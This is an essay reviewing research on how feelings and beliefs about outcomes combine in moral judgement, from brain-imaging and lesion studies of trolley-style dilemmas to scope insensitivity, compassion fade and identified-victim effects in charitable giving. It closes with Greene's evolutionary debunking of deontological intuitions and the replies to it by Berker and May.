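In *Integrative moral judgment*, Shenhav and Greene (2014) scanned 35 people while they read 48 dilemmas in which saving more lives meant actively harming someone. Each dilemma ended with one of three questions: which option would produce better results, which the participant would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable. Participants learned which question they had to answer only after reading the whole dilemma, and they responded on a four-point scale. Each person answered each question for 16 randomly chosen dilemmas.

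Participants consistently thought that the sacrifice would produce better results, and mostly differed over whether the results would be "somewhat" or "much" better. Their answers about feelings and the verdict covered the whole scale and averaged close to its midpoint. They took longest to answer the question about feelings, averaging 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the verdict and 4.1 for the results. Feelings can still be quick reactions, because comparing two feelings and reporting which is worse is a different task from having a feeling.

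Shenhav and Greene then compared each person's verdict on a dilemma with the average ratings that other participants had given its results and its unpleasantness. Both ratings predicted the verdict, in opposite directions:

acceptability of the sacrifice = constant + 0.60 × (how much better its results are) − 0.30 × (how much worse it feels)

If the results of a sacrifice move up one step on the scale, from "somewhat better" to "much better", its acceptability rises by 0.60 of a step. The sacrifice would have to feel two steps worse to cancel out that increase.

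Feelings explain more than outcomes do about why people accept some sacrifices and reject others, so it doesn't follow that outcomes matter twice as much as feelings. Across the 48 dilemmas, acceptability correlated at 0.52 with better outcomes and −0.60 with feeling worse, and the two predictors correlated at −0.42 with each other. From these figures we can calculate how much each predictor contributes when the other is held fixed and both are measured relative to how much they vary. The contributions are about 0.33 for outcomes and −0.46 for feelings. The ratings of outcomes varied little, so they could not explain much of the difference between one verdict and another.

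A weighted sum of this kind passes the test of combination, because both the feeling and the belief affect the verdict. But the same formula can describe people whose feelings respond to the believed outcome and people whose feelings don't. Suppose two people consider Footbridge with five workers on the track and then with fifty, and both rate the results of pushing one step better with fifty. The first person finds pushing equally horrible in both cases, so acceptability rises by 0.60. The second finds it one step less horrible when it would save fifty, so acceptability rises by 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90.

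To distinguish them, researchers would have to change the expected results of an act and ask the same person again how the act feels. Shenhav and Greene's participants answered only one question about each dilemma. There may be a connection, since the sacrifices that people expected to do more good also tended to feel less bad (a correlation of −0.42). But this correlation could have other causes. In some dilemmas the victim will die anyway, which might make killing them both do less harm and feel less horrible. People may also rate the results of an act more favourably because it doesn't upset them.

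In *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*, Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015) collected both kinds of rating and the verdicts from the same people. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 28 volunteers used two scales to rate terrible deeds, such as torturing a terrorist or forcibly removing a child's organs, and good ends that might justify them. One scale ran from "extremely appealing" to "extremely appalling", and the other from "extremely beneficial" to "extremely costly". The volunteers then judged how appropriate it would be to do one of the deeds to achieve one of the ends.

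Participants who rate emotional appeal and practical benefit on two separate scales can report that a good outcome has both. Shenhav and Greene asked only which option would feel worse to carry out, so participants could not separately report being moved by the thought of the five survivors. If people care about the five at all, as Cushman argues they must, some of their emotion favors saving them.

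### Where the two appraisals meet

Shenhav and Greene expected the emotional reaction to involve the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that responds to emotionally significant things. Its activity increased with how bad a sacrifice felt and how unacceptable people found it, but was not detectably related to how good they thought the results would be. The vmPFC was more active when people gave overall verdicts than during either of the other tasks. If it only produced feelings, it should have been at least as active when people considered only their feelings. Shenhav and Greene concluded that the vmPFC combines the amygdala's response with an assessment of outcomes.

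Activity in the two regions rose and fell together most closely when people considered how the options felt, less closely when they gave a verdict, and least closely when they considered results. This also fits the conclusion, since a verdict should depend partly on the amygdala's signal. But the difference between verdicts and results in how closely the regions' activity matched only just reached statistical significance. Amygdala activity was also more closely related to the verdict in people whose verdicts depended more on feeling, but that result narrowly missed significance.

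Hutcherson and colleagues also found that activity towards the front of the vmPFC was related to the overall verdict. But in their study, emotional ratings correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate, the insula and the superior temporal gyrus, and not in the amygdala. Ratings of costs and benefits correlated with activity in the temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Hutcherson and colleagues think the brain computes the two appraisals independently and in parallel, then combines them in the vmPFC.

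If the appraisals were fully independent, the brain would combine feelings and beliefs about outcomes only when it reached a verdict, without either updating the other. A brain scan can't establish that no updating occurred, because beliefs could have shaped a feeling years earlier even if the brain now computes the two separately. The actor who has rehearsed pushing a stunt performer until it no longer bothers her might show this pattern.

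More generally, it is hard to infer a mental process from an active region, because one region can have several roles. *How does morality work in the brain?* mentions several other roles for the vmPFC, including following social norms and relating other people's intentions to the outcomes of their acts. Any of these processes might be more active when someone decides what is morally acceptable than when they decide which option saves more people. Damage to the region is better evidence that judgement depends on it, although damage rarely removes just one process.

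### Damage to the vmPFC

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 scenarios adapted from Greene's collection to six people with vmPFC damage on both sides, and compared the six with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Most of the six scored normally on tests of intellect, but they had weak bodily reactions to emotional pictures. According to interviews and their families' reports, they also felt much less guilt, empathy and embarrassment than most people.

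The six patients answered normally in the non-moral scenarios and in impersonal ones such as Switch. They also answered normally in eight personal scenarios where the harm had no good justification, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and all six rejected the harm every time. Their answers differed only in 13 hard personal dilemmas, such as the crying baby. In each, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group approved of the harm.

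In the hard dilemmas, patients approved about twice as often as healthy people, and their odds of approving were 4.7 times as high. People sometimes mistakenly describe this as patients approving nearly five times as often. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, give the patients' approval rate as 70.5%, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Dividing by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.5 to 1 for the healthy group, an approval rate of roughly one in three.

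Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know moral rules and apply them explicitly. On this view, without a strong aversion to the act, they can follow the rule that it is better to save more people, but they still reject pointless harm because they know that harming people is wrong. May and colleagues, reviewing the neuroscience of moral judgement, similarly deny that these patients resemble psychopaths. They argue that the patients lack the gut feelings that guide all sorts of decisions, including where to eat, but are not callous or remorseless. This is hard to reconcile with the severe loss of guilt and empathy that Koenigs and colleagues recorded, unless someone can care about others without feeling much for them in the moment.

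In 2010, Moretto and colleagues linked the missing emotional response more directly to moral judgment. They measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger responses to the dilemmas were less likely to endorse harm for the greater good, and patients with vmPFC damage showed no such response before endorsing it. This is better evidence than a general finding that the patients are unemotional, because it concerns their reactions to the dilemmas.

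It is still unclear how well patients with vmPFC damage think about outcomes. *How does morality work in the brain?* cites evidence that they have trouble representing the abstract consequences of their decisions. If so, they may approve of more sacrifices because little stops them, rather than because they consider the consequences more carefully. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* also describes an anatomical objection. The patients' damage apparently included a frontal area that Greene had connected with favouring better outcomes, so on his theory they should have had more difficulty reaching consequentialist verdicts.

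### Dementia and heart rate

Studies of dementia can include larger groups of patients, although the damage is more widespread. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi et al., 2026) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia. This disease alters personality and social conduct early on and affects the vmPFC among other regions. These patients tended to favour consequentialist answers and showed less empathy. People with Alzheimer's disease usually kept their aversion to harm even as their reasoning declined, so the shift in moral judgement is not a general effect of dementia. The review found only one study each of Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and dementia with Lewy bodies, too few to draw conclusions about any of them.

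*Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* links patients' changed moral judgement to the vmPFC, although the disease destroys tissue in many parts of the brain. Most of the patients' damage was in the anterior temporal lobes, but those with less grey matter in the vmPFC gave more consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas.

Weaker feelings don't fully explain these patients' judgments. In some of the studies that Capitani and colleagues reviewed, the patients judged attempted harm more leniently than healthy people did, and accidental harm more harshly. A general loss of feeling about harm should have made them more lenient in both cases. The researchers concluded that the patients have difficulty combining what a person intended with what happened. We would expect someone who gives too much weight to outcomes to judge a failed murder leniently and an accident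 harshly. It would be hard to call such a person a good consequentialist, though, because intentions help to predict what people will do next.

A study of healthy people used heart rate variability, the normal variation in time between heartbeats, as an indirect measure of how well the brain and internal organs work together. This variation comes partly from vagus nerve signals. People whose heart rate varied less at rest gave more consequentialist answers, so weaker bodily signals went with more approval of sacrifice, as in the patients' results. However, process dissociation showed that lower variability went with higher U, the measure of concern for outcomes, and was unrelated to D, the measure of aversion to harm. If weak bodily signals increased approval by reducing aversion to harm, D should have been lower.

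### Does the vmPFC combine feelings or change them?

Damage to the vmPFC shifts verdicts in one direction, although damage to a region that weighs feelings against outcomes might be expected to make them erratic. Shenhav and Greene raise this puzzle and propose that aversion to a harmful act influences the verdict mainly through the vmPFC, whereas explicit reasoning about outcomes can also bypass it. In the weighted sum, damage would then push the weight on feelings towards zero and leave the weight on outcomes mostly intact.

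Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, object that if the vmPFC only combined signals, damage to it would let aversion affect the verdict directly and make patients more deontological. This assumes that aversion can affect the verdict directly, which Shenhav and Greene deny. Hu and Jiang instead propose that the vmPFC regulates emotion. It first appraises an act against a moral principle, such as not killing innocent people, which helps produce an aversion to the act. It then reappraises the act in light of the situation, which can weaken the aversion. On this view, patients with vmPFC damage never develop the aversion properly, so their calculation of outcomes determines their verdict.

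The ultimatum game provides some support for this view. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers more often than healthy people do, even though they lose money by doing so. Neither a general lack of emotion nor a general preference for better outcomes can explain that. Hu and Jiang think healthy people feel insulted too, but that their anger subsides when they consider what they would gain by accepting.

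Koenigs and colleagues instead explain the contrast by distinguishing social emotions such as guilt and compassion, which the damage dulls, from anger at personal provocation, which it leaves poorly controlled. Imagining harm to strangers depends on the social emotions, while a real insult provokes anger. Scientific American's *When morality is hard to like* describes a third possibility, in which reason and emotion work together to produce guilt and compassion. On that account, the vmPFC helps combine states such as sadness and affiliation with expectations about what will happen, so patients with damage there have trouble forming feelings of guilt and compassion.

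These accounts imply different kinds of integration. If the vmPFC only weighs signals, a belief about outcomes can outweigh a feeling without changing it. If it regulates emotion, a change in the belief should change the feeling, as the updating test requires. And if it helps to form guilt out of expected outcomes, the belief is already part of the feeling before the vmPFC weighs it. The patients' verdicts are consistent with all three accounts. A more informative experiment would measure feelings before and after a belief changes. For example, participants could receive an unfair offer and then learn that the other player had no choice. If the regulation account is right, healthy people's anger should fade more than the patients'.

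### Damage to the hippocampus

People need the hippocampus to imagine scenes as well as for memory. McCormick and colleagues gave a lightly adapted version of Koenigs's 50 scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage from an inflammatory brain disease. The patients approved of 33.8% of the sacrifices in the hard personal dilemmas, compared with 65.0% in a group of 11 healthy men. The two groups gave similar answers to the other scenarios, so the patients evidently followed the stories.

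When McCormick and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, most of the healthy men described a horrible first reaction followed by thoughts about the lives they could save. They had also pictured the hard dilemmas in particularly vivid detail. The patients mostly hadn't pictured them that way, and said they had relied on gut feeling. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients' aversion to the act dominated because they could not visualise the consequences properly.

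This would mean that a person's belief about outcomes can have little influence on their judgment. One dilemma involves a submarine captain who must shoot a dying crew member to leave enough oxygen for the others. The patients read that the others would survive, and nothing suggests that they misunderstood. But if they couldn't picture the crew coming home, that knowledge may have influenced them less than the thought of firing the gun.

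Other evidence makes this explanation less certain. The patients had stronger skin responses than the healthy men in every kind of scenario, even non-moral ones such as harvesting turnips. They may therefore have been more aroused in general rather than unusually horrified by killing. *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) also mentions an earlier study in which patients with damage involving the hippocampus judged normally on the whole, though a minority gave far more consequentialist answers.

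The healthy groups also differ between studies. McCormick's healthy men approved of 65.0% of sacrifices in the hard dilemmas, almost as many as the patients with vmPFC damage (70.5%), while Koenigs's healthy participants approved of about a third. The men with hippocampal damage therefore approved about as often as Koenigs's healthy participants. Each study's comparison with its own control group may still be sound, but each study had only five or six patients, so an unusual control group could account for some of the apparent effect.

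### Damage to the basolateral amygdala

Van Honk and colleagues found that people with a damaged amygdala approved of fewer sacrifices than healthy people did. If the amygdala produces the aversion that stops people from pushing the man, they should have approved of more. The study tested five people in South Africa with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that had damaged the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides and spared the rest. In 15 of the scenarios, killing or risking someone's life would save others. The patients' approval rate in these was 61 percentage points lower than that of 11 healthy people from the same region, and every patient's rate was lower than every healthy participant's.

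All of the healthy participants would divert the trolley in Switch, and none of the patients would. In another dilemma, testing a vaccine would kill one person and save millions. All but one of the healthy participants approved, and none of the patients did. In interviews about the trolley, the patients understood that more people would die if they did nothing. Four of the five said the sacrifice was too distressing, or that it "hurts too much". The fifth could not explain her choice, except to say that it felt like the best thing to do.

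Van Honk and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between parts of the amygdala. In rodents, the basolateral part supports choices based on an outcome's current value, while the central and medial parts support habitual choices. A rat without a working basolateral amygdala keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A scan that treats the amygdala as one region could therefore pick up an aversion to acts from one part, even though another part is needed to value outcomes. This would reconcile the patients' answers with Shenhav and Greene's results, and mean that the amygdala as a whole can't simply be equated with rule-based feeling.

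It also supports Cushman's point that outcome-based reasoning depends on caring about the outcome. According to van Honk and colleagues, the vmPFC can use the motivational value of outcomes only if the basolateral amygdala supplies it. If so, the patients would accurately predict what the trolley will do, but the five lives would have too little emotional weight in their decision.

However, the patients' own explanations fit equally well with a stronger aversion to killing, without saved lives mattering any less to them. In rodents, the basolateral amygdala also restrains the central amygdala, so losing the basolateral part could strengthen this aversion. Van Honk and colleagues include both effects in their account, and the experiment can't separate them. Two results favour the stronger aversion. The patients responded normally to non-moral scenarios, some of which require comparing outcomes.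 More than half of them also approved of encouraging a vaccine that would protect many people from a deadly disease but make a few ill. They could evidently accept some harm for a better outcome when they did not have to kill a particular person.

Van Honk and colleagues describe the patients as relying on action-based value alone, but that doesn't easily explain why the patients refused to divert the trolley, since people haven't learned to associate pulling a switch with punishment. Someone who refuses because pulling the switch will kill a man has predicted an outcome. The patients may have responded very strongly to the death they would cause and much less to the deaths they would allow.

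*Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) found that the generosity of people with this damage fell more steeply as the recipient became socially more distant, and that differences in empathy did not explain the result. This complicates van Honk and colleagues' earlier speculation that these patients do not routinely distinguish between themselves and other people, which was based partly on their unusual generosity to strangers in an investment game. Apparently, people can be unwilling to sacrifice a stranger without being more generous towards strangers.

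## Do moral feelings grow with the number of people affected?

Someone may believe that a famine threatening three million people is far worse than one threatening three, yet feel much the same about both. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people affected. A person whose concern grows only a little fails the strict version of the scaling test but passes the modest one.

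Writers often confuse scope insensitivity with two other findings. Compassion fade is a fall in feeling or helping as the number of victims rises. The identified-victim effect is a tendency to give more to a particular person, such as a child with a name and a photograph, than to people described only by statistics. A donor who gives $20 to save one child and $20 to save eight is insensitive to scope, but her compassion has not faded. If she gives $20 for a named child and $10 for an unnamed one, the difference is not evidence about scope, because the number of victims is the same.

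### Paying to save birds

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity comes from a dispute that followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. After the spill, an American law required the government to issue rules for putting a price on damage to natural resources. One method was contingent valuation, in which researchers describe an imaginary programme and ask people what they would pay for it. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) advised the government on the method.

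Desvousges (2010), in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, a reissue of work from the early 1990s, describes an experiment that he and his colleagues ran to check its accuracy. Shoppers read that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil and said how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. (People usually call this the seabird study, although the birds were migratory waterfowl.)

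A power function is a convenient way to describe how strongly a response depends on numbers:

feeling = n^a

Here n is the number of victims, and the feeling about a single victim counts as 1. The exponent a determines how fast the feeling grows.

| Number of victims | a = 1 (proportional) | a = 0.3 (weak scaling) | a = 0 (no scaling) | a = −0.1 (fading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
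| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 1 | 0.50 |

At a = 0.3, a thousand times as many victims produce about eight times as much feeling, and the thousandth victim adds roughly one four-hundredth as much as the first. The average offer for birds rose by 10% when the number of birds increased a hundredfold, so a was only about 0.02 by the same formula.

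Spending to save human lives seems to scale better with the number affected. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of 12 projects to prevent deaths from flooding. Participants allocated an average of £13,175 to save one person in the UK and £721 per person to save 32, or about £23,000 in total. They spent 1.75 times as much to save 32 times as many lives, which gives an exponent *a* of about 0.16. To save 10,812 people, they allocated about £76,000. The £100,000 limit may have held down the amounts for the largest groups, but only two or three participants reached it for groups of 32 or fewer.

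### Does compassion fade?

*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) argues that feeling may be strongest for a single victim and begin to decline with the second. The researchers showed 208 Swedish students an appeal for Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing hunger, for Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or for both. The students could offer up to 70 kronor in an imaginary donation. They offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. When another 168 students could give away money they had just earned, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. This difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

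In the next experiment, 107 students gave 24.9 kronor to an appeal for one child, 23.4 to an appeal for two and 21.3 to an appeal for eight. Sensors on their faces recorded activity in the muscle that draws back the cheek in a smile. This activity fell from 0.41 standardised units for one child to 0.12 for two and 0.09 for eight.

The decline in these experiments was in pleasant feelings. The students had rated how positive they felt about donating, and activity in the muscle is a sign of pleasure. Activity in a frowning muscle was highest for eight children, though the trend was not significant. The students may have enjoyed the thought of helping one child more than helping eight, without being any less troubled by eight hungry children. In the experiment with earned money, they rated their feelings after deciding what to give, so giving more may have made them feel better, rather than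 the reverse.

Describing the children as a family removed the decline. Another 131 students offered 31.8 kronor for one child, 20.0 for eight unrelated children and 32.1 for a family of eight. Västfjäll and colleagues think that people respond to a family as a single unit, much as they do to an individual. But the students also thought the family needed more help than the unrelated children did (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), which is reasonable because the same parents have to feed all eight children.

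*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, reports a negative effect of the number of victims. In the original experiment, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israeli students to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. The students offered most for a single child whose name, age and picture they had seen. But when another team repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, the number of children made no detectable difference to donations, distress or sympathy.

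The Americans could offer at most $5 and offered about $3 on average, so the limit may have hidden some differences. The team also pointed out that even a flat response is strange, because eight dying children should be more distressing than one. The evidence that compassion falls as the number of people affected rises is therefore weaker than the evidence that it does not rise in proportion.

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler looked for the same pattern in the brain. They scanned 25 participants reading 200 headlines about people in danger, from a single person to tens of thousands, mixed with 100 warnings that the participants might lose credits in a lottery. When the people in danger were in the UK, where the participants lived, brain responses shrank as the number of people grew. When they were abroad, the response was low for one person, higher for moderate numbers and low again for the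 largest. In the lottery trials, responses in some brain regions grew with the number of credits at risk, which shows that the participants could register large numbers when their own winnings were involved. But a weaker brain response does not necessarily mean weaker concern, and the sample was small.

### One child or a statistic

In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Greece. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May attracted much less attention, but the media also covered it much less, so we can't tell how people would have responded had they known as much about it.

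Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, made a more controlled comparison. They paid 121 people at an American university $5 each to complete a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia and a short account of her poverty. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

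Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson reduced donations to Rokia to $1.36 and left donations in response to the statistics almost unchanged, at $1.26. A later experiment used arithmetic questions to get some people to think analytically and encouraged others to attend to their feelings. The first group gave Rokia $1.19 and the second gave her $2.34, while donations in response to statistics again hardly differed. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought can weaken sympathy for one victim but does little to create sympathy for millions.

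Their evidence about sympathy itself is weaker. In the first experiment, participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and the ratings did not differ significantly between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. But the ratings correlated more strongly with donations among people who had read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). Perhaps people felt much the same in every group but relied on the feeling more when thinking about one child.

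To test the effect of identifying a victim, Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students to imagine a train leaking toxic chemicals and choose between two emergency plans. Plan A carried equal chances of 60 and 40 deaths, and Plan B equal chances of 150 deaths and none. About half chose B, although it would kill more people on average. In another version, B's better outcome included the death of one engineer, who was named and shown in a photograph. Only 34% chose B in this version, though its expected death toll had risen only from 75 to 75.5. Västfjäll and colleagues attribute the change to the identified victim. But many students had said they were attracted to B by the chance of no deaths, and an unnamed engineer's death would have removed that chance too.

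Later research has found a much smaller identified-victim effect. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 estimates and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference in Small's first experiment, before the lesson, was more than eight times as large. Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly for single victims, and most reliably for a photographed child in poverty. When studies identified a group of victims, the average estimate was slightly negative.

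Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same estimates, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average fell to 0.002. They also ran a modified version of Small's experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classifies this attempt as failed. It gives a 95% range in which identifying the victim explains at most 0.3% of the variation in donations.

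People may feel more for an identified victim without giving more. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 people. Information identifying a victim produced stronger feelings but did not increase the amounts people said they would give. In one study, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer produced stronger feelings but lower donations than a description of the hospital's work.

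### Comparing numbers side by side

A number is hard to evaluate on its own. Most people do not know whether 2,000 is a large or a small number of birds to lose in a year, so the figure does little to help them decide how much money to offer. Small and colleagues similarly note that numbers of lives do not fit any obvious scale, whereas percentages run from 0 to 100. Comparing 2,000 birds with 200,000 gives people a scale. It also exposes inconsistency, because a person who has just offered $80 for the smaller number would find it odd to offer $78 for the larger.

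Psychologists call judging one option alone separate evaluation, and judging several together joint evaluation. Each shopper in the bird study saw only one number, whereas each of Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's participants considered all 12 flood projects, which may partly explain why their payments scaled better with the numbers. In another of Kogut and Ritov's experiments, people who considered only one appeal gave more to a single child than to a group, while people who considered both appeals gave similar amounts to each.

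A method called unit asking uses the same principle. Moche and colleagues told 984 Americans about a kindergarten that wanted Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Those who were only asked for a donation offered an average of $47. Those who first said how much they would give to one child then offered an average of $90 for all 20. Unit asking makes people more consistent, but their donations are still far from proportional to the number of children. The first question may also work partly as an anchor, because people think of an amount for one child that then seems too small for 20.

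People who see appeals for different numbers of children don't always give more to the larger groups. In Västfjäll's study of facial muscle activity, each student saw appeals for one, two and eight children, but in separate blocks, and donations still fell as the number of children rose. Direct comparison can also make people more consistent by reducing what they give to one person. When Small and colleagues put Rokia's photograph and the famine statistics in the same letter, donations averaged $1.43, compared with $1.14 for the statistics alone and $2.38 for Rokia alone.

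### What a flat answer might mean

People may give the same answer to two questions without placing the same value on the two outcomes. The bird questionnaire described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population, 20,000 as less than 1% and 200,000 as about 2%. A shopper who mainly wanted the species to survive would have seen all three losses as minor. Others may have treated the question as a request to support wildlife and named the sum they usually give to a good cause. Either way, $80 would not be their estimate of what 2,000 birds are worth.

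Attention to percentages is harder to defend when the victims are people. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats it as a mistake, because knowing about people who can't be helped should not discourage anyone from helping those who can be. Saving ten lives is as valuable in a country of millions as in a village of 200.

Donation experiments have a different problem. Five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are, so a donor who cares only about outcomes has no reason to give more when more children are hungry, unless the size of the need changes how much good the money would do. Kogut and Ritov's experiment avoids this problem because the drug cost the same whether it would save one child or eight, so a contribution towards saving eight should have seemed much more worthwhile.

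The Americans in the replication reported similar distress about one dying child and eight, and neither a donor's budget nor the effectiveness of her gift can explain why. But their ratings might hide a difference, because each person read about only one case and rated it from 1 to 7. Someone who gives a 6 to one child's illness may be comparing it with other sad stories about one child. To find out whether distress stays the same, researchers would need a measure that doesn't let people reset the scale for each story.

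### "On Caring"

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, accepts that his feelings can't grow in proportion to large numbers, but argues in his 2014 essay "On Caring" that he can act on the numbers anyway. He would willingly spend a few minutes or a few dollars to clean a single bird covered in oil. He reasons that the bird's suffering matters no less when thousands of others are in the same state, so saving them all is worth at least the value of saving one multiplied by the number of birds. At $3 a bird, saving 2,000 would be worth at least $6,000 and saving 200,000 at least $600,000, even if the two disasters feel similar.

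Soares thinks it is impossible to feel 200,000 times as much, so he doesn't conclude that he should try. He also can't pay the amount the multiplication implies, particularly since the same reasoning applies to every other large problem. He advises people to stop using the strength of the feeling to measure how much is at stake, and to do what someone who could feel the full size of the problem would do. He compares this to courage, which a person can have while afraid.

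Soares's argument still depends on feeling, because he takes the value of one bird from his sympathy for it and multiplies that value by the number of birds he believes are affected. His feelings do not grow with that number, but the judgement he recommends does. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) defends a similar combination of feeling and reasoning, although it acknowledges that empathy is selective and does not grow in proportion to the number of people affected.

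One objection to this multiplication is that if the sight of one struggling bird makes Soares offer more than he would on reflection, multiplying by 200,000 also multiplies the error. Another is that the harm of bird deaths may not simply add up, since losing the last thousand birds of a species seems worse than losing a thousand out of millions. The second objection is weaker for human deaths, because each person has a life to lose regardless of how many others are in danger.

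Noticing the mismatch between feelings and numbers may not lead people to do more for the many, although Soares hopes it will. In Small's experiment, people who learned about the mismatch gave less to Rokia and no more in response to the statistics. This is weak evidence against Soares, because the participants were passers-by with $5 to spend and later researchers could not reproduce the underlying effect. The experiment's one-paragraph lesson about bias also didn't tell people to decide what one victim is worth and then multiply by the number of victims, which is the step Soares's argument depends on.

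## Is the gap between feeling and calculation a defect or a safeguard?

Soares tells people to trust the multiplication when their feelings are weaker than it warrants. In the footbridge case, the same advice would mean pushing the man, because five lives count for more than one however horrible the push would feel. The advice is good if people are reacting to something that doesn't matter. But they might be reacting to something the numbers leave out, or the feeling might stop them from acting on numbers they have got wrong.

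### The case against the feelings

Greene and Singer have made the best-known case for ignoring the feeling when it conflicts with calculation. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene compares some emotions to an alarm and others to a currency. An alarm-like emotion is a simple command, such as "Don't do it!", that tends to dominate the decision. Currency-like emotions give each consideration a weight, so a person can add up the weights. Greene distrusts the alarm-like emotions, and he suspects that consequentialist judgements also need emotion, but of the currency-like kind.

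His explanation of the alarms is evolutionary. Our ancestors could hit and push one another long before they could reason abstractly, and they survived by cooperating, so an immediate aversion to close-range violence would have served them well. They couldn't kill by pulling a lever, so killing that way sets off no alarm. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, quotes Singer, who argues that it makes no moral difference whether a killer uses a method our distant ancestors had or one invented in the last two centuries.

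Greene explains the desire for retribution similarly. Most people want wrongdoers to suffer even when punishing them will do no good. A desire to punish for its own sake made people cooperate without having to work out when punishment would be useful, just as hunger makes animals eat without any knowledge of nutrition. People still feel this desire when punishment benefits nobody, and philosophers then construct theories on which wrongdoers deserve punishment.

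Greene compares deontological philosophers to Alice, who praises the people she dates for their wit or kindness. Her friend notices that she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. The friend can suspect that Alice is choosing by height without refuting anything she says about wit. Deontological theories permit diverting the trolley but not pushing the man, and require us to rescue the drowning child but not the distant one. Greene argues that these verdicts match the strength of our feelings, which would be an odd coincidence if the theories came from pure reasoning.

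Greene claims that inclinations that arose as by-products of evolution are unlikely to match an independent moral truth. He does not claim that every such by-product is a mistake, and he has no objection to birth control or to loving an adopted child.

Berker reconstructs the main argument roughly as follows, and Greene has accepted the reconstruction:

1. The emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is up close and personal.
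2. Whether a harm is up close and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. Deontological intuitions therefore respond to something irrelevant and, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no real weight.

### What do people respond to in Footbridge?

Berker agrees with nearly everyone that it doesn't matter morally whether a killer uses his bare hands or acts from a distance, but he doubts that people are responding to closeness. Greene's 2001 definition of a personal harm excluded harms that come from deflecting an existing threat, but the philosopher Frances Kamm has a counterexample. Five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path, and pushing the turntable would move them out of the way but crush a bystander. The push counts as a personal harm under Greene's definition, yet it seems permissible.

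Berker also accuses Greene of swapping one distinction for another. Greene classifies the dilemmas by whether someone creates a new threat, but when he asks whether the difference matters, he talks about closeness. Creating a new threat is less obviously irrelevant than closeness.

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) turns this into a general problem for debunkers, people who try to discredit moral beliefs by explaining where they come from. A debunker has to show both that a belief rests mainly on some factor and that the factor is morally irrelevant. May thinks it is hard to show both for a large class of beliefs. For example, a bad smell is irrelevant to whether embezzlement is wrong, but it barely affects what people think of embezzlement. Disgust at a corrupt politician may well affect their opinion of him, but it is a response to his corruption, which is relevant.

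Similarly, May says that people object to pushing someone intentionally or as a means to an end, rather than to pushing as such. Pushing as such would be morally irrelevant, but only someone who is already a utilitarian will find it irrelevant that the push was intentional or a means to an end.

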